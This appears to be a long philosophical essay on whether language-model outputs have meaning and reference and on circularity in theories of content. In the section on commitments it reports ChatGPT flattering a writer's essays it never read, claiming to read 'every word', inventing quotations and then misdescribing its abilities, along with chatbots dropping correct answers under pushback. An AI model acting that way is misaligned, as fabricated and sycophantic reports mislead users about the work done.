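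On their account, the deciding factor is how a speaker's brain selects words. Psychologists who study speech think that a concept activates several related entries in a mental dictionary, and the most active entry shapes what the speaker says. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and the speaker says something like "tennis bat". The entry's history then determines which word it is. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a noise began as an imitation of the sound.

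Stone and Stojnić think LLMs select words in a comparable way. Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences of "racket" towards words like "serve" and others towards words like "din", and these vectors influence the model's output. A word selected this way keeps its ordinary meaning, just as a chess program's moves are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

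The account explains what Sita's word "bat" refers to without appealing to an intention to refer, since she selected the word for the mammal. But the slips don't show that meaning requires no intentions at all. The contestant intends to speak English and the doctor intends to write it, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that a general intention determines which language is being used, and that language's conventions determine what "rats" means. To reject this, Stone and Stojnić need their claim that selecting words with the right history is enough for meaning even when nobody intends to speak any language. They can't use LLMs as evidence for that claim, because LLMs are the case in dispute.

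Pronouns provide separate evidence against the view that speakers' intentions determine meaning. Stone and Stojnić take an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake about Reagan's sex, even if they know the speaker had Thatcher in mind. A rule that matches the grammatical object of one clause with that of the other seems to override the intention. On this view, the sentence about the red glasses has several underlying structures, each with its own fixed reading. Something must still determine which structure an LLM has produced, and the surrounding text won't always do so.

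### How a name in an LLM's output might refer

In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch keeps Kripke's chains but replaces the speaker's intention with the LLM's design. He thinks Kripke needed the intention only to exclude people who stop using a name as others do. An LLM, unlike a person, isn't free to stop, because its builders designed it to go on using words as they are used in its training text.

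Mitchell Green objected that LLMs don't use words in "just the same way" as people, because LLMs store statistical information as vectors and can't look at a beach ball and describe it as red. Koch replies that he meant LLMs continue the same naming practices as people, not that they share people's mechanisms or other abilities. His reply seems fair, since Kripke's theory is partly meant to explain how people refer to things they couldn't recognise.

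A harder case for Koch is a user who asks a chatbot to name her aardvark. The chatbot might output "Napoleon" and then suggest a bath for Napoleon. The name now seems to refer to the aardvark, although the chatbot's design has not changed. Koch therefore needs something besides the design to explain when a chain breaks.

Green's own account uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it meant, and "mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of that sentence would contain no words. LLMs are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their outputs are real words with their ordinary meanings.

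Koch answers that a phatic act requires an intention to produce words of a particular language, since a competent speaker whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go". But grammar has no influence on a cough, so Green can exclude it without mentioning intentions. Koch's better objection is that if he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger happens to have it, he hasn't referred to the stranger, however good his grammar is. Green could answer this objection by requiring a history for each word, as Stone and Stojnić do, but he would then need much of what he hoped to avoid in Koch's account.

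In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that there is any chain for an LLM to continue. He argues that an LLM uses posts on the internet only as data about sequences of words, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. He thinks its outputs get their meaning from the designers, who built it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat can display a truth about the temperature without intending anything. Wheeler and his son, both named Samuel, share an e-mail account, and when their bank's computer sends a message to "SAMUEL", the name refers to one of them even if nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

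Wheeler relies partly on what ChatGPT output when he asked how it worked, which is weak evidence of how it works. His comparison with counting isn't decisive either. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a photocopier's copies of "Shakespeare" refer to the poet whichever features of the ink the machine responds to, as long as it reliably reproduces words. They also doubt that designers' intentions can explain the meaning of outputs. If one team built a model to measure how probable sentences are and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot's text had meaning.

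Lederman and Mahowald suggest that most of an LLM's text has derived meaning, which it gets in two ways. Each word inherits its meaning from the training text, as a photocopy does from its original. The sentence as a whole is meaningful because the model responds to whatever makes its training text intelligible. A program that picked words at random might output "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance. They would count each word of that output as meaningful, but not the sentence.

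Grindrod uses Gareth Evans's 1982 distinction between producers and consumers of a naming practice. Producers can recognise the thing named and add new information about it. Consumers only use what others have passed on, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that LLMs are consumers. They depend on people for the practice, but human consumers do too, and they still use names in the fullest sense. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, mainly to deal with names that have several bearers. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later conversation might settle which bearer a name referred to.

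This seems a reasonable description of a model trained only on text, though a model that also processed camera images might learn to recognise things. But the role of consumer can't explain how a naming practice starts, and LLMs sometimes coin names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name clearly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nothing in the training text connected the name to him, so it can't have inherited its reference from that text.

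They doubt that users supply the connection, because a randomly generated prompt could have led to the same text. Readers might supply it, but they can also find a meaning in marks left by the wind. The simplest explanation, they argue, is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them best explains its behaviour. On that view, the example is evidence that LLMs have intentions.

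Stone and Stojnić reply with the example of a friend who plays the same game. He means to describe the revolutionary Paul Barras but gets the facts wrong and produces much the same text. They say the text is still about Robespierre, whomever he had in mind. But the original text doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly, because the pamphlet sounds more like the work of the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. If the name refers to whoever fits best, that is probably still Robespierre, but if a text fitted both men equally well, fit couldn't determine whom the name refers to. An intention could, if something inside the model favoured Robespierre.

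### English words with other contents

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation, but she wants to know what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of some of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this proposal, if such a system told a man named Muhammad his credit score, the name might refer to a famous boxer instead of to him.

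In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever argue that the output "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk, because the system's English words could have different contents from ours. The system might have found a category in its data that people have no word for. People could then defer to the system by introducing a word for whatever it picks out, as Putnam used "elm" for whatever the experts picked out.

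If Stone and Stojnić are right, a strange category inside a chatbot wouldn't change what its English sentences mean, because the words get their meaning from their history in English. A loan officer who read "Lucie is high risk" would understand the sentence but could still be wrong about what the system had detected.

### Undertaking commitments

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom explains what sentences mean by their role in a practice of making claims and giving reasons for them, so a speaker needs more than words with the right history. Someone who asserts that a ball is red commits herself to its being coloured. She can't also claim that it is green all over, and other people may ask for her reasons. Listeners keep track of what each speaker is committed to and entitled to say. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but it wouldn't mean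 red, because it couldn't treat one claim as a reason for or against another.

LLMs do better than the parrot, since they can output consequences, reasons and retractions. But correction in training doesn't make them participants. A low rating for "126" makes that output less probable, but nobody has asked the model to justify or withdraw a claim. Pruning a rose also changes how it will grow, without making the rose a participant. Even if preference training gives the model's internal states a function, they can have that function without the model undertaking a commitment.

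Conversation looks more like what Brandom has in mind, because the chatbot can output "You're right" and a new answer, but Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots often gave up correct answers when users challenged them. They also discuss an exchange that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had sent ChatGPT links to her essays, and it output praise for work it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was reading the essays, it output that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines she hadn't written. After she objected, it output an apology and a new account of what it could read, which was also misleading. A person who sincerely takes back a claim also gives up whatever depended on it, which ChatGPT didn't do here.

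People also bluff and give in under pressure, and we still hold them to what they said. So a few bad conversations don't exclude LLMs, and a model that kept its claims consistent would come closer to what Brandom requires. It would still be unclear who had undertaken the commitment, because the same weights serve a huge number of conversations, and what the model outputs in one usually has no bearing on the others. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had been misinformed about fares by the chatbot on its website. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had output.

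Brandom's account doesn't seem to rule out counting a machine as a speaker if people held it to its claims and it held them to theirs. But counting it as a speaker wouldn't show that physical facts alone fix meaning, because Brandom explains meaning by what speakers are committed and entitled to, and he doesn't reduce these norms to physical facts.

### What the sentence means and what the system means

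In another of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He means Mary, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his words refer to Jane. So even for people, what a sentence means on an occasion can differ from what the speaker means by it.

A chatbot's sentence might have a public meaning even if the chatbot means nothing by it. The public meaning depends on which language the words belong to and how that language combines them, while what the chatbot means, if anything, depends on the chatbot. According to Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends to affect her audience's thoughts partly by getting them to recognise that intention. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have such intentions, because their training rewards whole texts for pleasing raters, and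 nothing guarantees that it consistently favours texts with one content over texts with another. When ChatGPT outputs a sentence calling an essay "stunning", they can still criticise the sentence as unwarranted praise without supposing that ChatGPT has an opinion of the essay.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that without a speaker's intention there is no sentence, only a string that readers pretend is a sentence. Oddly, this implies that a chatbot's "68 + 57 = 126" isn't false. If Stone and Stojnić are right, it is false even if nobody ever reads it, like a misprint in an unopened book. But its content is still derived, since the numerals and the "+" get their meaning from the people whose language they belong to. Whether the chatbot also means anything by them depends on whether its internal states have content and on what those states lead it to do.

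## The objection that the grounds of meaning already presuppose meaning

A chatbot's "+" may mean addition because people mean addition by it. People may mean addition because they follow a rule for the sign, or because they treat some uses of it as correct. But it seems that only a creature with thoughts can follow a rule or treat a use as correct, and thoughts have content. An explanation of content that starts from either ability may therefore be circular.

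The objection takes several forms. When the explanation appeals to norms, it runs as follows:

1. Norms for the use of a word ground its meaning.
2. People's attitudes, such as accepting a rule, ground those norms.
3. The content of an attitude is part of its ground, since nobody can accept a rule unless the acceptance is about that rule.
4. Ground is transitive. If A grounds B and B grounds C, then A grounds C.
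5. Nothing grounds itself, even in part.

Premises 1 to 4 imply that content partly grounds content, and premise 5 rules that out. "Circle of ground" is a convenient name for explanations that fail in this way.

The argument has a gap, however, because the content at the start and the content at the end may be different facts. Putnam's word "elm" may get its meaning from what botanists believe about trees, and nothing in that explanation grounds itself. Closing the gap requires premises 1 to 3 to hold for all content. The botanists' beliefs then depend on norms too, those norms depend on further attitudes, and the series either returns to an earlier fact or never ends. An endless series isn't strictly a circle, so objecting to it requires the extra premise that grounds must stop somewhere. Even without that premise, the series wouldn't explain why there is any content at all, because every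 step presupposes some.

This is why human content can ground a machine's derived content without circularity. The figures on a till mean prices because of what shopkeepers and customers think, and those thoughts don't depend on the till. Circularity is a problem for original content, or for a single account meant to cover both people and machines.

A theory of meaning can also presuppose meaning in a harmless way. A geologist needs meaningful words to explain how granite formed, but the granite formed before anyone could speak. Similarly, a philosopher needs meaningful words and thoughts to state a theory of meaning, but the theory is circular only if it counts her thoughts, or someone else's, among the grounds of meaning.

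### Designers' intentions

The "E" on a pocket calculator is an error message because the designers intended it as one. This explanation ends with the designers' intentions, and it would become circular only if someone explained those intentions in the same way.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argues that a similar problem arises for a system that has to give meaning to its own symbols. He is criticizing computationalism, the view that the mind is a digital computer that manipulates symbols by explicit, step-by-step rules. The symbols in such a computer either mean something to it or they don't.

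If thinking consists in manipulating meaningful symbols, the system needs some of these symbols before it can think. It can't have acquired those first symbols by thinking, so they must be built in.

Now suppose the symbols mean nothing to the system, just as "End" on a washing machine's display means something to the owner but not to the machine. The system would have to connect its symbol "gold" with gold through causes alone. But people's uses of "gold" have countless causes, including jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Müller follows Putnam's later work in holding that the right cause stands out only because speakers want to refer to that metal. A system whose symbols mean nothing to it doesn't want anything, so it will never connect the symbol with gold.

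Müller calls this a paradox of intentions. He concludes that, on either supposition, computationalism implies that some meaning is innate. He thinks a computer is even worse off than the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in an English manual. That man at least understands English, knows that Chinese is a language and may want to learn it.

The paradox seems to prove too much. A desire to refer to gold is already about gold. If symbols could get their content only from desires like this, people would also need a desire with content before any of their symbols could have content. Müller suggests that desire is what people have and computers lack, and that it isn't computational. But that doesn't explain how a desire comes to be about gold. Whatever does explain it can't be another desire of the same kind, and we would need a reason to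 think a machine couldn't have it.

If babies are born with meaningful symbols, those symbols presumably came from evolution, which has no intentions. In that case, a process without intentions can produce meaning, and training might be another such process. Müller requires that no step in acquiring meaning involve a mental process other than the manipulation of meaningless symbols. Natural selection meets this requirement because it isn't a mental process. His argument therefore works best against the idea that a system could interpret its own symbols from scratch, which causal theories and teleosemantics don't rely on.

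### Rules that speakers have to understand

A toddler who happens to push a bishop diagonally across a chessboard acts in accordance with the rules of chess without following them, whereas a player who makes the same move is following them. Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*, think that in all uncontroversial cases the difference is in the player's mind. She intends to follow the rule, and the rule is part of her reason for making the move.

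Suppose words and thoughts both get their content from rules that people follow. To follow a rule R₁, Jones must intend to follow it. Her intention has content, so she must be following a second rule, R₂, which gives it that content. To follow R₂ she needs another intention, which needs a third rule, and so on. She would have to follow infinitely many rules before she could follow any.

If only words get their content from rules, the regress doesn't start, because Jones's intentions can get theirs from something else. But this makes thought prior to language. Wittgenstein criticised a similar picture he found in Augustine, in which a child learns to speak as if it had arrived in a strange country and already had a language, only not this one. Glüer and Wikforss think that nobody sympathetic to the later Wittgenstein could accept this view, though other philosophers can. Hattiangadi and Schoubye,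 for example, explain Sita's word "bat" by starting from her concept of the animal. They then need an account of concepts that doesn't appeal to rules she understands.

Wittgenstein faced this problem in the early 1930s. He held that the rule a person follows is the one she intends to follow, but he also thought that anything in her mind could be interpreted in many ways. On Glüer and Wikforss's reading, he escaped the problem by giving up the idea that rules guide speech, and from then on he merely compared meanings to rules. They acknowledge that nearly all other commentators disagree.

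One could instead keep the rules and drop the intention. Wittgenstein wrote that he obeys a rule "blindly", and Crispin Wright concludes that the most basic rule-following is done for no reason. Glüer and Wikforss object that nothing then distinguishes rule-following from behaviour that just happens to be regular. Quine made a similar complaint in 1935. He thought that people couldn't have adopted all the rules of language explicitly, because they would have needed a language to do it in. But he also thought that calling a rule "implicit" in behaviour risks turning it into an "idle label". *Against Content Normativity* calls this the "dilemma of regress and idleness".

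*Rules Regresses* argues that the choice is slightly more complicated than that, and philosophers have looked for a position in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normativity, Alexander Miller suggests that accepting a rule can cause a person to apply it without inferring what it requires. This would answer Boghossian's regress, in which applying a general rule requires an inference and every inference requires following a further rule. But accepting a rule is still a state with content, so Miller's suggestion doesn't explain where all content comes from.

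Comparing rules of meaning to laws still leaves the explanation relying on content. If the rules bound speakers whether or not they accepted them, as laws do, speakers wouldn't need the intention. But a law is in force because a legislature passed it, and the legislators knew what they were voting for, so the explanation would rely on the content of their thoughts instead of the speakers'. For a rule to be in force whatever anybody thinks, something other than legislation or acceptance has to put it in force.

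### Treating a use as correct

Brandom's account of commitments was meant to avoid this difficulty. He agrees that explicit rules lead to a regress, so he tries to find norms in what people do. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, describes the account's stages. At first, creatures respond to one another's actions by hurting or pleasing each other. Later their rewards and punishments become symbolic, and later still they also react to one another's reactions. Brandom calls the dispositions behind this behaviour practical attitudes, and he hopes that norms can arise from them.

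*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) points out that the explanation is circular if normative attitudes can be understood only in terms of their content. If treating a use of "green" as correct means judging that it is correct, that judgement already has content, so it can't be the source of all content. If treating the use as correct is just smiling at it, the explanation isn't circular, but any finite series of smiles and frowns fits infinitely many norms, just as Jones's sums fit both plus and quus.

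Gideon Rosen raised a related objection in 1997. People sometimes approve of mistakes, so Brandom can't hold that a use is correct whenever people treat it as correct. Brandom instead appeals to how it would be proper to treat the use. Rosen compares this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer if and only if someone correctly attributes it to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't explain what makes a Vermeer authentic. Brandom's account of norms likewise presupposes norms, and because he explains content in terms of norms, the circularity affects his account of content too.

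Kiesselbach replies that the practice is circular but the explanation of it is not. People adjust their reactions to one another until those reactions settle, as singers in an unaccompanied choir tune to each other. Each singer's pitch depends on what the others just sang, so no singer's pitch can be explained without the others. A philosopher who describes this practice also takes part in it. When she calls a reaction appropriate, she is reacting to it, and her remark affects how others will react.

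This explains how people come to agree, but a whole community could agree on the wrong answer, such as 10p for the price of the ball that really costs 5p. Kiesselbach can still call their answer wrong, as a participant with reactions of his own. On his view, anyone who calls an answer wrong is doing the same. This is a reasonable account of what people use the word "wrong" for, but it doesn't identify facts that make the answer wrong. He therefore avoids the circle by declining to say what grounds the norm.

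Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, also reads Brandom's book in a way he thinks is neither circular nor reductive. He admits this reading requires correcting Brandom's own description of what the book does.

### The interpretation that makes most sense of someone

Jones sees dark clouds and picks up an umbrella. She may believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or she may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract water. Both interpretations fit what she did, but the first makes her more reasonable.

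Interpretationism holds that an interpretation of a person is correct because it makes her out to be reasonable. According to Chalmers's *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, the basic idea is that a person has whichever contentful states best rationalise her actions, subject to certain constraints. Chalmers traces this idea to Frank Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis, among others. J. Robert G. Williams has recently developed the view in detail. (He is not the Iwan Williams who looks for structural content in LLMs.) In an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions, he says that part of its appeal is its scope. Causal theories may work for words that refer to ordinary objects, but he doubts that they can explain what "of" means, or what highly theoretical beliefs are about.

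Interpretationists disagree about what counts as making someone reasonable. Davidson wanted an interpretation to make most of a person's beliefs true. Lewis, as Robert Williams reads him, wanted it to make those beliefs rational given the person's evidence. If Jones has seen only a forged bank statement, Lewis's standard favours crediting her with the false belief that the statement supports over a true belief she has no reason to hold.

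This account might be circular at several points, most obviously in its use of an interpreter. If Jones's beliefs were whatever some expert would judge them to be, the expert's own judgements would need content. But Lewis uses the interpreter only as a vivid way to ask which assignment of contents best fits the facts about Jones. An assignment can fit best even if nobody ever makes it, just as a route across a city can be the shortest before anybody has measured it.

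Evidence and action are harder to deal with. Picking up the umbrella is an action because Jones intends to do it, and the clouds are evidence for her because she perceives them. Intentions and perceptions both have content, so Robert Williams explains them by their biological functions and uses interpretation only for the beliefs and desires that come between them. This removes the circularity, but the dispute over what the frog's cells represent then applies to his theory too.

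Reasonableness may also depend on minds. Suppose an inference is reasonable because thoughtful people would approve of it. Their approval has content, so reasonableness would be partly grounded in content, which it is supposed to ground. Robert Williams avoids this circle by adding basic normative facts about which beliefs the evidence justifies and which actions those beliefs and desires justify. There is no circle if these facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. But if they are additional to the physical facts, then physical facts alone don't ground content.

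A physicalist could instead define reasonableness mathematically. She might count people as reasonable to the extent that their degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and their choices have the highest expected value. This definition does not appeal to minds. But the sceptic can still ask why this is the right principle to apply to Jones's behaviour, rather than another that yields different beliefs.

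Robert Williams illustrates a version of this problem with a community whose members report lengths as bare numbers. They say that a table's length is 2, and their neighbours, who use a different unit, give another number. Both practices work well, but neither number is purely a fact about the table, since each depends on a choice of unit that could have been different. A theory of content might contain a similar choice, for instance in its appeal to causes or to natural properties. Williams counts an ingredient of a theory as arbitrary if one could change it and still serve the purposes for which people attribute beliefs. He thinks people attribute beliefs partly to give one another reasons, which works only with someone who responds to reasons. So on his view the appeal to rationality isn't arbitrary.

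This answer doesn't have to make the account circular again, even though purposes themselves have content. Carpenters have a word for length because they want planks to fit, but a plank's length doesn't depend on what carpenters want. Similarly, people's purposes could explain why they are interested in one relation between minds and the world without making that relation hold for Jones.

Indeterminacy remains a problem. Robert Williams describes an interpretation on which a person believes that the universe is empty outside the small region she can perceive and affect. All her actions would still make sense. A demanding standard of reasonableness helps rule out this interpretation, since nothing in her evidence suggests that the rest of the universe is empty. But the more interpretationists rely on facts about what evidence supports, the more they have to explain where those facts come from.

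### Norms that need no thoughts

A theory can avoid the circle by grounding meaning only in things that have no content themselves. Teleosemantics does this by appealing to functions that come from natural selection, since a frog's ancestors didn't have to intend anything for selection to give their states a function. Its main difficulty is that the facts about selection may fit several contents equally well.

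With her notion of primitive normativity, Ginsborg tries to stay closer to how people experience their own use of words. A child who has been putting green blocks in a box might add another and take this to be appropriate, although she has no concept of green and knows no rule. Ginsborg thinks something similar underlies speech. According to the encyclopedia entry, a speaker's disposition to use a word in a certain way determines which meaning it has, and her attitude to those uses makes it meaningful rather than mere noise. The attitude doesn't guide or justify her use of the word. A mistake is a use that departs both from what she is disposed to do and from what she is disposed to regard as appropriate.

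If taking a use to be appropriate is a thought about that use, it has content, and the account again presupposes what it was meant to explain. Miller similarly doubts that anyone can take this attitude to a word without already taking it to have a meaning. If the attitude is only a feeling or a disposition, the earlier objections apply. Smith is disposed to answer "28" to "19 + 19" and presumably regards the answer as appropriate, so the account implies that it is right. Miller argues that Ginsborg's defence of dispositions doesn't answer the objection from finitude either.

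Sultanescu, whom the entry also discusses, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. Whether a use is correct must not depend on the speaker's view of it, but the speaker must have some view of it, or the use would be arbitrary. Sultanescu thinks Ginsborg's account meets the second demand but not the first, and that changing it to meet the first would make it fail the second.

If we describe blind rules, Brandom's reactions or Ginsborg's attitudes richly enough to single out one meaning, they seem to have content already, but if we describe them without content, they fit too many meanings. This pattern in the proposals so far doesn't prove that every proposal must fail. Someone who accepts Lewis's natural functions, for instance, can hold that a ground without content is enough once naturalness has excluded the strange candidates.

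### Contents that depend on one another

Two contents can depend on each other without either grounding the other. Consider a pair of equations:

- x + y = 10
- x − y = 4

The two equations together settle that x is 7 and y is 3. Once we know either number, we can work out the other, but neither has its value because of the other.

Perhaps the physical facts settle contents together. What Jones means by "+" is connected with what she believes about sums, and an interpretation has to assign both at once. If the same physical base grounds the whole assignment, no content has to come first, so nothing grounds itself. This seems the best reply to the general form of the objection, because it shows that contents can be interdependent without grounding one another in a circle. The physicalist still has to show that the base is rich enough to fix a single assignment. Otherwise it could leave several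 open, just as the equation x + y = 10 allows x and y to be 7 and 3 or 6 and 4.

The reply doesn't rescue the view that people must understand the rules that give them all their content. Glüer and Wikforss argue that the regress remains even if rule-following, thought and language depend on one another. They are right about this case, because Jones needs a contentful intention to follow the rule that is supposed to supply content, whereas neither number in the equations has to have its value before the other.

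### Saying what content is

Some philosophers don't want to reduce content to anything else. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker aimed to trace the connections between ideas such as rule, correctness, mistake and understanding, without trying to ground them in anything more basic. A dictionary can define "buy" by "sell" and "sell" by "buy" and still help someone who knows one of the words. Such circles are harmless because no one claims that selling grounds buying.

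Glüer and Wikforss object that calling an account a clarification doesn't make a regress harmless. If the account implies that before she can follow any rule, Jones must already have followed another, then rule-following is impossible, however modest the account's aims. A clarification that avoids this regress can help us understand talk about meaning, but it is compatible with both physicalism and its denial, so it doesn't show whether physical facts fix what anything means.

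Greenberg (2014), in *Troubles for Content II*, argues that identifying the grounds of content isn't enough to explain what content is. For example, the fact that an act is torturing a cat for fun grounds its being wrong. But many wrong acts don't involve cats, and even a complete list of wrong acts would probably not reveal what wrongness is. Greenberg wants what he calls a constitutive account, which explains what it is for something to be wrong, or to have content. Such an account doesn't have to be reductive, so it may use words like "means" and "believes".

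He thinks an account of this kind helps explain why the grounds are grounds. Facts about law and custom are part of what makes a killing a regicide. This would be puzzling if we didn't know that a regicide is the killing of a king, and that being a king depends on how other people are related to you. More generally, if being F consists in being G, then a fact can make something F only by making it G.

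The same demand applies to content. Putnam means elm by "elm" because he defers to experts, and an expert means elm because she can recognise the trees. Adding "or defers to someone who does" to a theory of the expert's concept may give the right answer in both cases, but Greenberg argues that the theory then no longer explains what having the concept is. A physicalist who added that training grounds the content of a network's states would face the same problem, because she would still need to explain what the frog, the expert, Putnam and the network have in common.

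Greenberg doesn't claim that everything has a constitutive account, or that such an account always provides the whole explanation. People can know that torturing cats is wrong without agreeing about what wrongness is, so physical facts might ground content even if nobody ever finds out what content is. But it would be harder to tell whether they do in disputed cases. For instance, we can't settle whether an LLM's states have content by comparing them with a list of examples if the dispute is about whether they belong on the list.

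### Machine text that changes human usage

Language models learn from people's writing, and people pick up some phrases from the models' output. Later models then learn from what those people write. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, study this loop, which they call recursive semantic normalisation. They cite estimates that people had used LLMs on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and on roughly 14% of the text of United Nations press releases by the end of that year. They also cite a preprint reporting that words typical of LLM output have become more common in unscripted speech. They note that findings like these concern who or what produces text, not yet what words mean.

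But meanings could change too. Suppose chatbots often used "nuanced" for anything with more than one part, people copied them, and after five years the word meant this in English. The chatbots' output would be among the causes of the new meaning, and later models could inherit it. This causal loop isn't a circle of ground, because the word's old and new meanings are different facts at different times, so neither has to ground itself.

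Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models retrained on their own output gradually lose the rarer patterns in the original data. The social loop can operate even if nobody retrains a model, and people or institutions select what survives in it. Liapis and Panagopoulos attribute no normative authority to the machines, and hold that a phrase a model produces can become part of a norm only if people take it up. So someone who thinks that a community's use grounds meaning can accept the loop by adding only that machines may influence that use.

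A real circle would require two things to get their content from each other at the same time. Suppose a loan officer uses "high risk" to mean whatever the bank's chatbot means by it, while the chatbot's words mean whatever people like her mean by them. If neither had any other source of content, "high risk" would mean nothing. In practice the phrase keeps its meaning because English speakers used it long before there was a chatbot to defer to.

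## Consciousness, basic meaning facts and accepting indeterminacy

Suppose that no physical fact makes Jones mean addition. Some philosophers say that her conscious experience does, others that an immaterial act of thought does, and others that her meaning addition is a basic fact with no deeper explanation. A few accept that nothing fully settles what she means. If any of them wants to treat Jones differently from a machine that functions as she does, their answer has to include a reason for the difference and not just assume one.

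### Knowing what one means

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist would naturally write down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits the speaker's behaviour too, since every rabbit has undetached parts. She could point to an ear and then to a foot and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But she would first have to translate the local word for "same", and if she translated it oddly enough, "undetached rabbit part" would still fit the answers. Quine concluded that no fact makes one translation right and the other wrong, and he thought the same was true of English.

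In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, first published in 1987, Searle (2010) treats this result as a reason to reject Quine's starting point, that there is nothing to meaning except behaviour. If that were true, there would be no difference between meaning rabbit and meaning undetached rabbit part. But Jones knows that by "rabbit" she means rabbit, so there must be more to meaning than behaviour.

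This is less effective against Kripke's sceptic, who grants Jones perfect access to her own mind as well as to facts about her behaviour. If she says she knows that she means addition, he asks what she means by "addition". Quine can also agree that Jones's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, because that is trivially true in her own language. Her confidence suggests that she knows something, but it doesn't identify the fact that makes it true.

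A chatbot can also output "By 'plus' I mean addition", and hardly anyone would take this as proof that it means addition. Searle treats Jones differently because she has a first-person point of view. But each person can apply his argument only to their own case, so nobody can use it to tell which other things have such a point of view.

Searle later argued that an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to have conscious states. A network that could never be conscious would then have no content of its own. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* explains, his argument starts from the observation that one always thinks of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane, for example, can think of the same man as Superman or as Clark Kent. Searle held that only consciousness can settle which way it is. But a network can have one pattern of activation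 for "Superman" and another for "Clark Kent", with different effects on its output. Searle has to deny that these are two ways of representing the man. Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle can deny this only because he has already built consciousness into his notion of a way of representing.

### Whether meaning plus feels different from meaning quus

Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that pains and itches have a feel but no content, and that beliefs have content but no feel. They argue that thinking has an experiential character of its own, in addition to any images or inner speech. Philosophers call this cognitive phenomenology. Pautz describes one of their examples in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content*. Someone might hear the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about guests and then as a remark about going to see one's family. They say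 the experience changes even though the sound is the same.

Terence Horgan and George Graham use cognitive phenomenology, the experience of having a thought, to answer Quine and Kripke. They hold that thinking of a rabbit is a different experience from thinking of undetached rabbit parts, and that the experience determines which thought it is. They reason that our thoughts plainly have determinate content, that physical facts can't give them that content, and that only cognitive phenomenology is left to do so. The view that experience grounds content in this way is called phenomenal intentionality.

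Kripke compared experiences to headaches, which aren't about anything. Horgan and Graham can fairly reply that some experiences do seem to be about things. Seeing a ball seems to present something round, without our having to interpret the experience first. But it is still hard to see how an experience could favour plus over a function that differs from it only at numbers Jones will never consider. She could probably tell the difference between thinking of addition and thinking of addition with an exception for enormous numbers. But the sceptic suggests that her ordinary thought, the one she has when she adds up a bill, has always been about a quus-like function, even though she has never thought of an exception. To rule this out by experience, she would need to know what that would have been like.

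Galen Strawson's answer to how experience can make content determinate was "It just can." White, in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, calls claims to have solved the problem this way "largely programmatic". White tries to do better for perception, where attention and the grouping of shapes affect what an experience is like and, White argues, what it represents. Nobody has done anything similar for large numbers. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, point out that if experience determines content, the two must vary together in the right way, and they doubt that this happens outside perception.

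Pautz asks what cognitive phenomenology is. If it is a pattern of brain activity, then anyone whose brain has a certain pattern must be thinking that two plus two equals four, even if the pattern is cut off from everything else and plays no part in counting or in seeing groups of objects. Pautz finds this absurd. It would also be a brute fact that the pattern goes with thoughts about plus rather than quus.

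If the experience instead consists in what a state does, including its causes and effects outside the body, then functional facts settle what Jones means, and the objections from finitude and error return. The remaining option is that the experience is basic. Horgan and his colleagues seem to favour this, since they say their view might amount to dualism. But anyone willing to accept a basic fact can say that the fact that Jones means addition is basic, without appealing to experience.

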